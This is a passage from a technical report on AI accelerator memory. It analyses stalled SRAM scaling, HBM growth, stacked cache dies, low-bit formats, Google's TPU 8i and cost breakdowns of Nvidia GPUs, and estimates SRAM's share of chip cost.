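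A large shared memory holds one copy of the data for all the cores and reduces HBM accesses. Google's test captured this benefit because it measured the power of the whole TPU v4 package, including HBM. A simulation that left out off-chip energy would have missed most of the benefit. A small local buffer can therefore be the best choice even on a chip that benefits from a shared memory a thousand times larger than the buffer.

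### Much larger caches

*GPU Domain Specialization via Composable On-Package Architecture* (2021), by Fu, Bolotin and colleagues at Nvidia, proposes COPA-GPU, a design that puts extra cache on a separate die in the same package. In simulation, a version with 16 times the cache and 1.6 times the DRAM bandwidth of an ordinary GPU ran training 31 percent faster and inference 35 percent faster. Because cache and bandwidth changed together, the full gain can't be attributed to the cache alone. The study also predates the widespread use of large language models, which are far too large to fit in a cache of several hundred megabytes.

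*Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (2026) tests a prototype that runs small language models from gigabyte-scale caches. It compares the prototype with llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers.

| Users served at once | llama.cpp, time per token (ms) | Prototype, time per token (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6 | 4.2 | 11.5 times |
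| 2 | 49.0 | 8.4 | 5.8 times |
| 8 | 82.1 | 24.4 | 3.4 times |
| 32 | 215.8 | 76.3 | 2.8 times |

These figures are for Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion weights. The gain is very large for one user, as the decode calculations predict for a chip that holds nearly everything it reads. It shrinks with more users because batching lets llama.cpp reuse each weight it fetches. The two systems also have different bottlenecks. A second user adds almost no time in llama.cpp, which is already waiting for weights. In the prototype, a second user doubles the time per token, so something other than reading weights, probably arithmetic, already limits its speed.

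Some of the speedup may come from better software rather than the cache. The speedup was slightly lower with Llama-2-7B, a model about twice the size, at 10.4 times for one user and 2.0 times for 32 users.

### A chip with 900 megabytes and no HBM

Jouppi and colleagues also compared Graphcore's MK2 IPU with TPU v4, using the results Google and Graphcore had submitted to the MLPerf industry benchmark. In 256-chip systems, TPU v4 was about 4.3 times as fast as the IPU at training BERT and about 4.5 times as fast at training ResNet, an image-recognition network. By Google's figures, TPU v4's peak arithmetic speed is only 1.10 times the IPU's, and its die is at least a quarter smaller.

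These results don't show that 900 megabytes of SRAM is too little to make up for a lack of HBM, because the two systems differ in too many other ways. The IPU has 1,472 small cores, while TPU v4 has two large ones. Each TPU's links to other chips total 300 gigabytes per second, against 192 for each IPU, which matters because the chips have to exchange results at every training step. Google and Graphcore each wrote their own software and put different amounts of work into tuning it. Google's results for systems of this size also come from an earlier round of the benchmark than Graphcore's.

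The detailed results don't clearly show that memory explains the difference either. ResNet has about 25 million weights, which take up 50 megabytes at 16 bits each and fit easily in an IPU's on-chip memory. BERT's 340 million weights would fill most of it. Yet the IPU did slightly worse on ResNet than on BERT, the opposite of what we'd expect if capacity for weights were its main handicap. However, training also stores many intermediate results, which can take up more room than the weights. Nvidia's A100 has far less on-chip memory than either chip, but it was roughly three times as fast as the IPU and only a little slower than TPU v4.

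Isolating the effect of memory would require running an IPU with HBM attached, or with part of its SRAM switched off, as Google did with CMEM. The comparison does show that a chip with more SRAM is not necessarily faster.

### What a lost megabyte costs

The experiments that change only the memory allow a rough estimate of the speed lost per megabyte. The table gives the total speed a chip loses when its on-chip memory shrinks and the average loss per megabyte removed.

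| Workload | Memory removed | Speed lost | Average loss per megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network on TPU v4 | 128 MB of CMEM | 50 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Google's production applications on TPU v4, average | 128 MB of CMEM | 15 percent | 0.12 percent |
| GPT-3 prefill, simulated A100 | 13.5 MB of L1 (192 to 64 KB per core) | 15 percent | 1.1 percent |
| GPT-3 prefill, simulated A100 | 30 MB of L2 (40 to 10 MB) | 11 percent | 0.35 percent |
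| GPT-3 prefill, simulated A100 | 40 MB of L2 (80 to 40 MB) | 0.01 percent | almost nothing |
| GPT-3 decode, simulated A100 | 70 MB of L2 (80 to 10 MB) | 0.7 percent | 0.01 percent |

At the density of TPU v4i's CMEM, a megabyte takes up 0.87 square millimetres, or about 0.1 percent of a die the size of the A100's. If arithmetic circuits in the same space would speed up the chip in proportion to their area, a megabyte is worth keeping only if it makes the chip at least 0.1 percent faster. In prefill, the speedup per megabyte is well above this threshold up to the A100's actual memory sizes and below it beyond them. In decode, it is below the threshold almost everywhere, but extra arithmetic circuits would do no better there because HBM limits decode's speed.

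These tests all change the memory and keep the arithmetic fixed, but when SRAM scaling stalls, a new process adds arithmetic and leaves the memory as it was. If Nvidia moved an A100-like design to a process with 1.56 times the logic density and spread the same L1 memory over 1.56 times as many cores, each core would have 123 kilobytes instead of 192. Its blocks would shrink from 128 to about 102 numbers on a side, and it would need 25 percent more data per cycle from the L2 cache. The A100's L2 can deliver 48 percent more than the cores need with full-size blocks, so prefill would lose little speed as long as L2 bandwidth grew with the number of cores. The smaller buffers would slow decode even less.

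Chips like Groq's keep the whole model in SRAM, so the amount of SRAM on each chip determines how many chips a model needs, regardless of their speed. A first-generation Groq chip has 230 megabytes, so removing one megabyte from each chip would increase the number needed for the same model by about 0.4 percent.

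## Deployed designs: where the memory capacity has gone instead

Designers who can't get cheaper SRAM can fetch more data from HBM, move part of the cache to a die made on an older process, or store the same data in fewer bits. Most large AI chips of 2025 and 2026 do at least two of these. Google's TPU 8i instead uses more silicon area for SRAM and has three times as much of it as its predecessor.

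### More HBM, and faster HBM

The table lists each chip's HBM, on-chip memory and peak arithmetic speed. The figures for TPU 8t and 8i come from Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026), and those for Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, come from StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. The B200's HBM capacity comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*, and Rubin's speed comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. For Nvidia's chips, on-chip memory means the registers, L1, tensor memory and L2 cache available in the finished product, but Rubin's total excludes L2.

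| Processor | HBM capacity (GB) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | On-chip memory (MB) | Peak speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 3.35 | 116 | 1.98 at 8 bits |
| B200 (2024) | 192 | 8.0 | 237 | 4.5 at 8 bits |
| Rubin (2026) | 288 | 19.2 | at least 191, without L2 | 17.5 at 8 bits |
| TPU v4 (2020) | 32 | 1.2 | 170 | 0.275 at 16 bits |
| Ironwood (2025) | 192 | 7.4 | 128 | 4.6 at 8 bits |
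| TPU 8t (2026) | 216 | 6.5 | 128 | 12.6 at 4 bits |
| TPU 8i (2026) | 288 | 8.6 | 384 | 10.1 at 4 bits |

From the H100 to Rubin, HBM capacity rose 3.6 times, HBM bandwidth 5.7 times and 8-bit arithmetic throughput 8.8 times. NVIDIA also quotes up to 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, which would make the bandwidth increase 6.6 times. Excluding L2 cache, on-chip memory rose 2.9 times, from 66 megabytes to at least 191. But Rubin has two dies to the H100's one, so on-chip memory per die rose only about 45 percent.

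The shift is clearer in Google's chips. From TPU v4 to Ironwood, HBM capacity and bandwidth both rose about sixfold while on-chip memory fell by a quarter, mainly because Ironwood has no CMEM.

Most of the growth in HBM capacity came from packaging. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) reports that DRAM density had only doubled in the previous decade, after earlier growing a hundredfold per decade. The H100 has five 16-gigabyte stacks of eight DRAM dies each, while Rubin has eight 36-gigabyte stacks of twelve dies each. Of the 3.6-fold rise in capacity, a factor of 1.6 comes from more stacks, 1.5 from taller stacks and only 1.5 from more bits per die. Bandwidth per stack rose from 0.67 to 2.4 terabytes per second, partly because HBM4's interface has twice as many data wires as HBM3E's.

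Stacking requires more than 1,200 signal wires to run vertically through each HBM stack. According to Patel and colleagues, these wires take up so much room that an HBM die is about twice the size of an ordinary DRAM die of the same capacity. Patel and colleagues also estimate that HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary memory in 2024.

The evidence mostly suggests that the HBM capacity in the table wasn't added to make up for stalled SRAM scaling. NVIDIA says Rubin needs its HBM capacity to hold larger models, longer contexts and the KV caches of more users, and doesn't mention SRAM scaling. NVIDIA also raised HBM capacity from 192 to 288 gigabytes between the GB200 and the GB300. Both are Blackwell products that TSMC makes on the same process, so a change in SRAM density can't have been the reason.

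Price also favors HBM over SRAM. Patel and colleagues estimate that SRAM costs about 100 times as much per byte as DRAM and about 30 times as much as HBM. Even if SRAM had become four times as dense at no extra cost, storing a model's weights in it would still cost about eight times as much as storing them in HBM.

Bandwidth is a better candidate, because faster HBM can make up for smaller tiles. By the square-root law, a GPU with 8.8 times the arithmetic and 2.9 times the on-chip memory needs 8.8/√2.9, or 5.2, times the bandwidth to multiply large matrices at full speed. If on-chip memory had grown as fast as arithmetic, 3.0 times the bandwidth would have been enough. Nvidia increased bandwidth 5.7 times. The agreement with the law may be a coincidence, since the law assumes that a chip has no spare on-chip memory, and large GPUs seem to have some. Decode also benefits from more bandwidth,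 and would have justified the same increase even if SRAM had kept shrinking.

Comparing memory growth before and after the stall also leaves open whether bandwidth replaced SRAM. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 16 gigabytes of HBM and 0.73 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and the larger version of the A100 of 2020 had 80 gigabytes and 2.0 terabytes per second. Over those four years, capacity grew by a factor of 5 and bandwidth by a factor of 2.8. In the four years from the H100 to Rubin, capacity grew more slowly than in the earlier period, and bandwidth grew about twice as fast. This pattern would be expected if bandwidth replaced SRAM, but language models also boomed in those years, and their decode phase depends on bandwidth.

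Google's training chip, TPU 8t, doesn't fit the pattern. It has the same 128 megabytes of on-chip memory as Ironwood and 2.7 times the peak speed, but 11.5 percent less HBM bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* attributes the lower bandwidth to Google's choice of slower HBM3E, which improves yield and lowers the cost of each chip. Google could accept less bandwidth partly because the 2.7 figure compares 4-bit arithmetic on TPU 8t with 8-bit arithmetic on Ironwood, and 4-bit numbers need half as much bandwidth.

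### Cache in a die of its own

AMD put the largest cache of its MI300X, launched in 2023, on separate dies from those that do the arithmetic. Four base dies hold the 256-megabyte last-level cache, 64 megabytes in each, along with the circuits that connect the GPU to HBM and to other chips. Eight compute dies sit on top, two on each base die. TSMC makes the compute dies on N5 and the base dies on N6, a refinement of its 7-nanometre process.

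Cache and analog circuits gain little from a newer process. Because AMD puts them on separate base dies, it can move the compute dies to a newer process and keep the base dies on an older one. It did this in 2025 with the MI350 series, whose compute dies are on N3P. The base dies are still on N6 and still hold 256 megabytes of cache.

A dense grid of copper pads, fused directly without solder, joins the two layers. Wires through the base die's silicon bring power and signals up from below. Because the connections are short and numerous, the cache can be both large and fast. Chips and Cheese gives its bandwidth as 14.7 terabytes per second, compared with 5.3 for the MI300X's HBM. In the site's tests, it also responded faster than the more distant half of the B200's L2 cache, so a cache in another layer need not be slower than one at the far end of a large GPU.

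Putting SRAM in a second layer made on an older process saves little on silicon. An SRAM cell measures about 0.027 µm² on N6, compared with 0.021 on N5 and N3E. If a memory block takes up four times the area of its cells, 256 megabytes cover about 230 square millimetres on N6 and 180 on N3E. At $26,000 for an N3 wafer and an assumed $10,000 for an N6 wafer, the silicon costs $33 on N6 and $66 on N3E, before losses from defects and the wafer's edge. Saving $33 on a GPU that sells for tens of thousands of dollars would not justify a second layer, and the bonding may well cost more than that.

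The stronger reason is space. The MI300X's compute dies measure about 115 square millimetres each, or 920 in total, and the cache would have made them 20 percent larger. Leaving out the cache and the external connections lets AMD use its most advanced silicon for arithmetic units and the small, fast memories that have to stay next to them.

To stack dies, AMD has to pay to thin the wafers, polish their surfaces almost perfectly flat and test every die before bonding, because one bad die or joint can ruin an otherwise good stack. AMD doesn't publish what this costs. Daryl Seitzer of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that stacked and separate SRAM dies make economic sense only for high-end AI and supercomputing chips, because of packaging cost, heat and a lack of common standards. He thinks cheap SRAM chiplets for the mass market are unlikely soon.

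Heat limits how the layers can be arranged. The compute dies produce most of it, so AMD puts them on top, against the cooler. They warm the cache underneath, which makes its SRAM leak more current, and all their power has to pass through the base die. Putting the cache on top is worse for speed because it traps the heat of the compute layer below. AMD's first desktop processors with stacked cache had this problem, and AMD later moved the cache under the cores.

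Few other AI chips of this period use this design. One is AMD's MI455X, from 2026, which places 2-nanometre compute dies over 3-nanometre base dies. Nvidia places the two dies of the B200 and of Rubin side by side, and each die has its own cache. *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, from heise online, describes TPU 8i as two compute dies, which contain the SRAM, next to a separate die for external connections. In their comparison of Rubin with the GB200, Ibarra and colleagues expect Nvidia's Feynman, the generation after Rubin, to stack dies much as AMD does.

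AMD's GPUs also suggest that a shortage of SRAM is not the main reason HBM has grown. If it were, the MI300X should have needed less HBM than its rivals, because it has more than twice as much last-level cache as the B200 and five times as much as the H100. Instead, it came with 192 gigabytes of HBM when the H100 had 80. The MI455X has 432 gigabytes, 50% more than Rubin.

### Fewer bits per number

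Neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers, so chipmakers have fit more numbers into the same memory by using fewer bits for each. The 128 megabytes of SRAM on TPU 8t can hold 67 million 16-bit numbers or 268 million 4-bit numbers. This fourfold gain requires no change to the memory circuits, and it applies equally to HBM and to every wire between HBM and the arithmetic units. When SRAM density still rose by 50 to 100 percent per manufacturing generation, the same gain would have taken two to three and a half generations.

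In practice the gain is a little less than fourfold, because the format also has to store scale factors. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so each small block of numbers shares a scale factor that stretches or shrinks those values to fit. Nvidia's NVFP4 format stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, for an average of 4.5 bits per number. MXFP4, an industry standard, stores one for every 32, for an average of 4.25.

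Ibarra and colleagues describe a Rubin mode that uses even fewer bits, storing each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. The matrix unit looks up the value as it multiplies. Each table takes up 64 bits and serves 512 weights, adding an eighth of a bit per weight. The eight values can be placed where the weights cluster instead of at fixed intervals.

Their example is Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights. The table extends it to other formats.

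| Format | Bits per weight | Size of the weights (GB) | Rubin GPUs needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 5,600 | 20 |
| 8-bit | 8 | 2,800 | 10 |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 1,575 | 6 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 1,488 | 6 |
| Rubin's lookup table | 3.125 | 1,094 | 4 |

Whether a model stays accurate at 3 bits depends on how its developers choose the table values and whether they train the model for the format. Ibarra and colleagues point out that NVFP4 adapts to each group of 16 weights, while one lookup table has to suit 512 weights.

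Using fewer bits per weight does not shrink everything stored on the chip. Matrix units usually add up products in 32-bit sums regardless of input width, and those sums fill much of the memory nearest the arithmetic. According to Chips and Cheese, the B200 can also expand 4-bit values to 8 bits as it loads them into tensor memory, where they then take up twice the space. In training, StorageReview reports, the optimizer still works on a 32-bit master copy of the weights, though that copy can stay in HBM.

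Chipmakers have also used narrower formats to speed up arithmetic, and faster arithmetic needs more data. On Rubin, 4-bit training arithmetic runs at 35 petaflops, twice the 8-bit speed. A tile with 1,000 running sums on each side needs 17.5 terabytes per second at the 8-bit speed. With 4-bit inputs, it yields twice as many operations per byte, so it needs the same bandwidth at 35 petaflops. Halving the width of the numbers therefore supports twice the arithmetic with the same SRAM and HBM, but leaves no memory to spare. In decode, where the arithmetic units are mostly idle, the full benefit goes to speed because the chip reads half as many bytes per token.

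The gains from using fewer bits per weight will run out. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave one bit per weight. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares Nvidia's GPUs with Ironwood at 8 bits because models already lose some quality at 4.

Rubin can also discard two of every four attention scores, which reduces the space the scores take up in tensor memory and the work of the next multiplication. NVIDIA calls this use safe and effective, but Ibarra and colleagues note in their Rubin analysis that the company has published no accuracy data for it. They doubt that half the scores can be discarded without losing accuracy.

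### Software that keeps data on the chip

Better software can get more out of a fixed amount of SRAM, and Google's 2026 work on its Ironwood chip gives measured examples. Google engineers spent hundreds of hours preparing the chip to run Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, outside the company's own systems. Ibarra and colleagues collected the results of each change.

One software change altered how Ironwood divides its VMEM during attention. The chip fetches a block of the KV cache from HBM while it computes on the previous block, so both have to fit in VMEM at once. The old software made both blocks about 16,000 tokens long, which left almost no room to fetch ahead. Google's engineers cut the compute block to 4,000 tokens and left the fetch block unchanged. Decode throughput rose from 64,900 to 96,300 tokens per second, a gain of nearly 50 percent. The test model had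 only 0.6 billion weights. A large model would gain less because it spends more of its time reading weights.

Another change merged two successive steps of Qwen3.5 into one program, so the first step's result no longer travels to HBM and back. The merged step ran 1.41 times as fast in decode and 1.60 times as fast in prefill. These figures cover only that step.

In a third case, the engineers added a second set of buffers so that the chip could move data and compute at the same time. This initially slowed one configuration, because the buffers used up on-chip memory (VMEM) that other work needed. The engineers recovered the space by reusing existing buffers and discarding temporary data sooner. The finished version raised whole-system throughput by 11.3 percent with 512 requests in progress.

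Gains of this kind require programmers' time rather than more silicon, and once the software is written, every chip of the same type benefits. They also show that part of the SRAM in today's chips is badly used. But most of them would have been worth having even if SRAM had kept shrinking, so they are not evidence of a response to the stall.

### TPU 8i: paying for more SRAM

TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as Ironwood or its training sibling, TPU 8t. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google's announcement of the two chips, Vahdat says Google sized the SRAM for the KV caches of reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Batching can't reduce the HBM traffic from these caches, but reading them from SRAM can. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google argued more generally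 in its conference talk that inference needs more HBM and more SRAM per unit of arithmetic than training does. Groq's chips go furthest in this direction and hold entire models in SRAM.

The extra SRAM in TPU 8i took the place of arithmetic circuits. TPU 8i has two compute dies, each with 192 megabytes and about 5 petaflops, while TPU 8t has one compute die with 128 megabytes and 12.6 petaflops. The additional 256 megabytes would cover about 180 square millimetres of N3 wafer, worth $66, the same as AMD's cache on that process. All 384 megabytes, split between two dies, would cover 16 percent of each die if the dies are at the reticle limit, and more if they are smaller.

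Neither of Google's engineering accounts names the manufacturing process, and press reports conflict. Tom's Hardware places both chips in TSMC's N3 family, while heise online writes that TSMC "apparently" makes at least the compute dies in 2-nanometre technology. Neither outlet gives a source, and Tom's Hardware's firmer wording is hardly enough to settle the question. The process makes little difference to the area of the SRAM. In the densest macros on each process, 384 megabytes would cover 97 square millimetres on N3E and 81 on N2.

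How much of a KV cache fits in SRAM depends mostly on the model. By Liminal's estimates, a user of Kimi K2 with a context of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.3 gigabytes of cache, more than ten times the SRAM of one TPU 8i. A pod of 1,024 active chips has 412 gigabytes of SRAM (counting a gigabyte as a billion bytes), enough for the caches of about 95 such users. With Llama 3-405B, which needs a much larger cache per user, the pod could hold the caches of 13. These are upper limits, because the chips also need SRAM for weights and intermediate results.

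Vahdat goes further and claims that the SRAM keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". That can be true only if the model is small, the context is short, or the operator spreads the model over very many chips. Each TPU 8i has about 700 times as much HBM as SRAM, and the weights of Kimi K3 in MXFP4 are 3.6 times as large as the SRAM of a whole pod. Gupta and Mugazambi are more careful and say only that the chip can hold a larger KV cache.

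Google says TPU 8i delivers 80 percent more performance per dollar than Ironwood. Vahdat credits this to the combination of the larger memories, twice as many host processors per server, a faster network with fewer hops between chips, and a new unit that combines results from different cores up to five times as fast. Gupta and Mugazambi write "up to 80%" and add that the gain applies particularly to large mixture-of-experts models with strict limits on delay.

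The SRAM's direct contribution to decode is probably small. TPU 8i's HBM can deliver 384 megabytes, the SRAM's full capacity, in 47 microseconds. If the chip reads each number once per step, the SRAM can save at most that much time per step. A service that generates 100 tokens per second for each user, one per step, spends 10 milliseconds on each step, so the saving is at most 0.5 percent. At 1,000 tokens per second, it is at most 5 percent. The SRAM could help more if the chip reads the same data several times in a step, or if it loads weights into the SRAM while waiting for other chips. The SRAM also saves energy. Still, it probably accounts for only a small part of the 80 percent.

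Other changes could easily account for the rest. Ironwood has no native 4-bit arithmetic, and halving the width of the weights alone can nearly double decode speed. TPU 8i's HBM is also 17 percent faster than Ironwood's and holds 50 percent more. Lower chip costs may explain some of the gain too. MediaTek reportedly designed TPU 8i, which ended Broadcom's position as Google's only design partner, and Tom's Hardware cites a Bank of America analyst's estimate that having two suppliers could cut the cost per chip by up to 30 percent. Google published a test of TPU v4 with its CMEM switched off, but it has not published one of TPU 8i with part of the SRAM switched off, and outside measurements so far cover only Ironwood.

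TPU 8i is one more reason to doubt that HBM and SRAM simply replace each other. It has three times the SRAM of TPU 8t and a third more HBM capacity and bandwidth, but 20 percent less arithmetic throughput. Google chose more of both kinds of memory for inference, even though the price of SRAM per megabyte had hardly fallen in six years.

Vahdat announced TPU 8i Max, a larger version of TPU 8i, in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (November 2026). According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, it would have twice the arithmetic, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of TPU 8i, which implies 768 megabytes of SRAM. TPU 8i Max is two TPU 8i chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, so the amount of SRAM per unit of arithmetic stays the same. The package saves space in the data centre and shortens the path between the two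 chips. Google has not announced a price or a delivery date.

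## Cost breakdowns: how much of an accelerator's cost is SRAM

Public cost breakdowns of AI chips don't list SRAM separately because it is part of the processor dies. Multiplying the cost of those dies by the share of their area that SRAM covers gives an estimate of its cost. For Nvidia's B200, the result is between 1.5 and 4 percent of the manufacturing cost, while HBM accounts for nearly half.

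### What a B200 costs to make

The most detailed public estimate is *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, from the research institute Epoch AI. It divides the cost as follows, and the last row is the remainder.

| Component | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45 percent |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17 percent |
| Dies and HBM lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16 percent |
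| Two logic dies | $900 | 14 percent |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 | 8 percent |

Most of the inputs are trade secrets, so Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, adds up the cost, and repeats this many times to get a typical result and a spread. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000, that 40 to 70 percent of the dies on it work (most likely 60 percent), and that HBM costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte (most likely $15).

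Packaging joins the two dies and the HBM stacks on one base. Epoch AI had no price for it, so it estimated Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging revenue and divided that by the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell GPUs it expected Nvidia to ship. When a package fails its tests, the dies and HBM inside are lost. Epoch AI assumes that 65 to 95 percent of packages pass, so this loss is the least certain item in the table, at $420 to $1,700.

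The estimate covers only manufacturing. It leaves out research, software, networking and Nvidia's profit, and real HBM prices vary by contract. One check gives Epoch AI's method some support. In 2025, US export rules stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 GPU to China, and the company wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided this by its estimate of the H20's manufacturing cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 GPUs, the same range as in independent reports.

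### The cost of the SRAM

A wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 square millimetres. At a yield of 60 percent, 39 of them work, so each costs $436 and a pair costs about $870. (Epoch AI leaves a 3-millimetre margin at the wafer's edge, which reduces the count to about 62 and raises the cost of a pair to $914.)

The next table applies the low and high estimates of SRAM share, 11 and 28 percent, to the $870. The low estimate is more realistic for a B200, because SRAM covers roughly 10 percent of each die, estimated by the same method as for the H100.

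| | SRAM covers 11 percent | SRAM covers 28 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the SRAM in two dies | $95 | $245 |
| Share of the $6,400 manufacturing cost | 1.5 percent | 3.8 percent |
| Share of a $32,000 selling price | 0.3 percent | 0.8 percent |

Including the SRAM's share of packaging losses would raise these costs by about a quarter. If only 40 percent of dies worked, the SRAM would cost $145 to $365.

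The selling price in the table is the manufacturing cost plus an 80 percent gross margin, and falls within the $30,000 to $40,000 range that Epoch AI cites from press reports. Nvidia's margin across all its products was lower, around 73 percent, probably because most B200s are sold inside servers with less profitable parts.

How much SRAM adds to an accelerator's price depends on how Nvidia sets that price. If Nvidia aims for a fixed percentage margin, a 4 percent cut in manufacturing cost lowers the price by 4 percent, but if it charges whatever customers will pay, the price doesn't change.

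The low estimate of $95 for a B200's 237 megabytes of usable on-chip memory works out at about $390 per gigabyte, or 26 times the price of HBM. That also agrees with an independent estimate by Patel and colleagues, who put the ratio at about 30.

These figures are for all the SRAM on the chip, but the stall is responsible for only a small part of that cost. Nvidia makes the B200 on an N5-family process, the last generation on which TSMC's SRAM cell shrank substantially. If Nvidia moved the same design to N3E, the pair of dies would cost $47 more at the low SRAM share, and $118 more at the high share, than if SRAM had shrunk as much as logic. That is 0.7 to 1.8 percent of what a B200 costs to make.

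This calculation uses Patel and Ahmad's estimate of a 35 percent rise in wafer price. The gap is much smaller in Epoch AI's cost data, which list $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer and $19,000 for a 3-nanometre one in 2024 and 2025. At that ratio, flat SRAM would add only $37 to $95.

### What the displaced arithmetic is worth

These figures leave out the opportunity cost of the area on a full-size die. If SRAM had shrunk as much as logic on N3E, the die would have room for 6 percent more compute at the low SRAM share and 16 percent more at the high one. If the GPU's speed rose by the same percentage and buyers paid for all of the extra speed, a $32,000 GPU would be worth $2,000 to $5,000 more.

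Real workloads would gain less, because extra compute speeds up prefill but not decode. Zhang and colleagues' half-size A100 took 1.82 times as long over prefill. At that rate, 6 percent more compute would speed up prefill by about 5 percent, and 16 percent more by 13 percent. A GPU that spends half its time on each phase would be 2.6 to 6.3 percent faster overall, which is worth about $830 to $2,000, or roughly 17 times the direct silicon cost of flat SRAM.

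Much of this value is Nvidia's profit rather than manufacturing cost. A customer could make up the missing speed by buying 2.6 to 6.3 percent more GPUs. Making the extra GPUs would cost Nvidia only $170 to $400 for each GPU in the original order, but the customer would pay full price for them, plus the cost of the electricity and space to run them.

The lost compute would be worth much less if the GPU were already at its power limit or the maker could add another die to the package. Even so, the stall probably costs more in lost compute than in silicon, at least for training and prefill.

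### Component spending from 2024 to 2025

Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* extends the institute's estimates beyond the B200 to the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It multiplies the cost of each chip's components by the number of chips made in each quarter. The ranges show how far each component's share would move if its cost were at the low or high end of what is plausible.

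| Component | Share in early 2024 | Share in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52 percent (48–56) | 63 percent (60–67) |
| Logic dies | 14 percent (12–17) | 13 percent (10–16) |
| Packaging | 19 percent (14–24) | 15 percent (11–19) |
| Other parts | 15 percent (13–18) | 10 percent (8–10) |

Epoch AI also calculated wider ranges by setting one component's cost at one extreme and all the others at the opposite extreme. These ranges overlap, because HBM's share could be as high as 62 percent in early 2024 and as low as 54 percent in late 2025. The share still likely rose, since an error in the price of HBM would probably shift the estimates for both periods in the same direction.

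HBM's share is higher here than in the B200 breakdown partly because these figures include the cost of HBM lost in failed packages in HBM's share. Counting it the same way for the B200 raises its HBM share from 45 to about 57 percent. By late 2025, Nvidia was also selling more of the B300, which has 288 gigabytes of HBM, 50 percent more than the B200.

Total component spending by the four companies rose from $22.0 billion in 2024 to $52.1 billion in 2025. Spending on HBM rose from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion, and spending on logic dies from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion. If SRAM covered 11 to 28 percent of the logic die area, it accounted for $0.8 billion to $2.0 billion of the 2025 logic die spending, at most about a sixteenth of HBM spending.

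Most of the chips in these two years used N5-family processes, so few of their designers had yet paid for a newer node on which SRAM didn't shrink. Logic's steady share therefore doesn't show that the stall is harmless.

### Memory prices in 2026 and 2027

Memory prices have risen steeply since the end of Epoch AI's data, but the price of ordinary DRAM rose first. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), a release from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, reports that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025. The firm expects a further rise of about 270 percent in 2026, which would bring the total increase to roughly sixfold in a year and a half.

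HBM prices didn't follow at first because buyers negotiate them a year ahead. Nvidia opened talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers still had more leverage. According to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025), early contracts for 2026 were well below 2025 prices, although suppliers later renegotiated some of them. HBM3E had cost four to five times as much as ordinary server memory, and TrendForce expected that gap to narrow sharply by the end of 2026.

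Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, reports TrendForce's November forecast that the average HBM price will rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, or from about $13.40 to $29.60 per gigabyte. The 2026 average is slightly below the $15 per gigabyte in Epoch AI's model, so the cost of the B200's HBM probably didn't grow much in 2026. At the 2027 average, its 192 gigabytes would cost about $5,700, and the whole GPU, including packaging losses, would cost about $9,900 to make instead of $6,400.

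Rubin uses the newer HBM4, which costs more. The table shows the cost of its 288 gigabytes at several prices. The last price is a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein, reported in Wccftech's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

| HBM4 price | Per gigabyte | HBM in one Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, TrendForce's minimum | $16 | $4,700 |
| 2027, low end of TrendForce's range | $24 | $6,900 |
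| 2027, high end of TrendForce's range | $44 | $12,700 |
| 2027, Bernstein | $53 | $15,300 |

Two full-size N3 dies would cost about $1,330, assuming $26,000 per wafer and the B200's yield. A design with SRAM on 28 percent of its area on N5 would have 38 percent on N3E, and at that share the SRAM in the two dies would cost about $500. Within TrendForce's range, the rise in HBM4 prices from 2026 to 2027 adds $2,200 to $7,900 per GPU, at least four times the cost of the SRAM.

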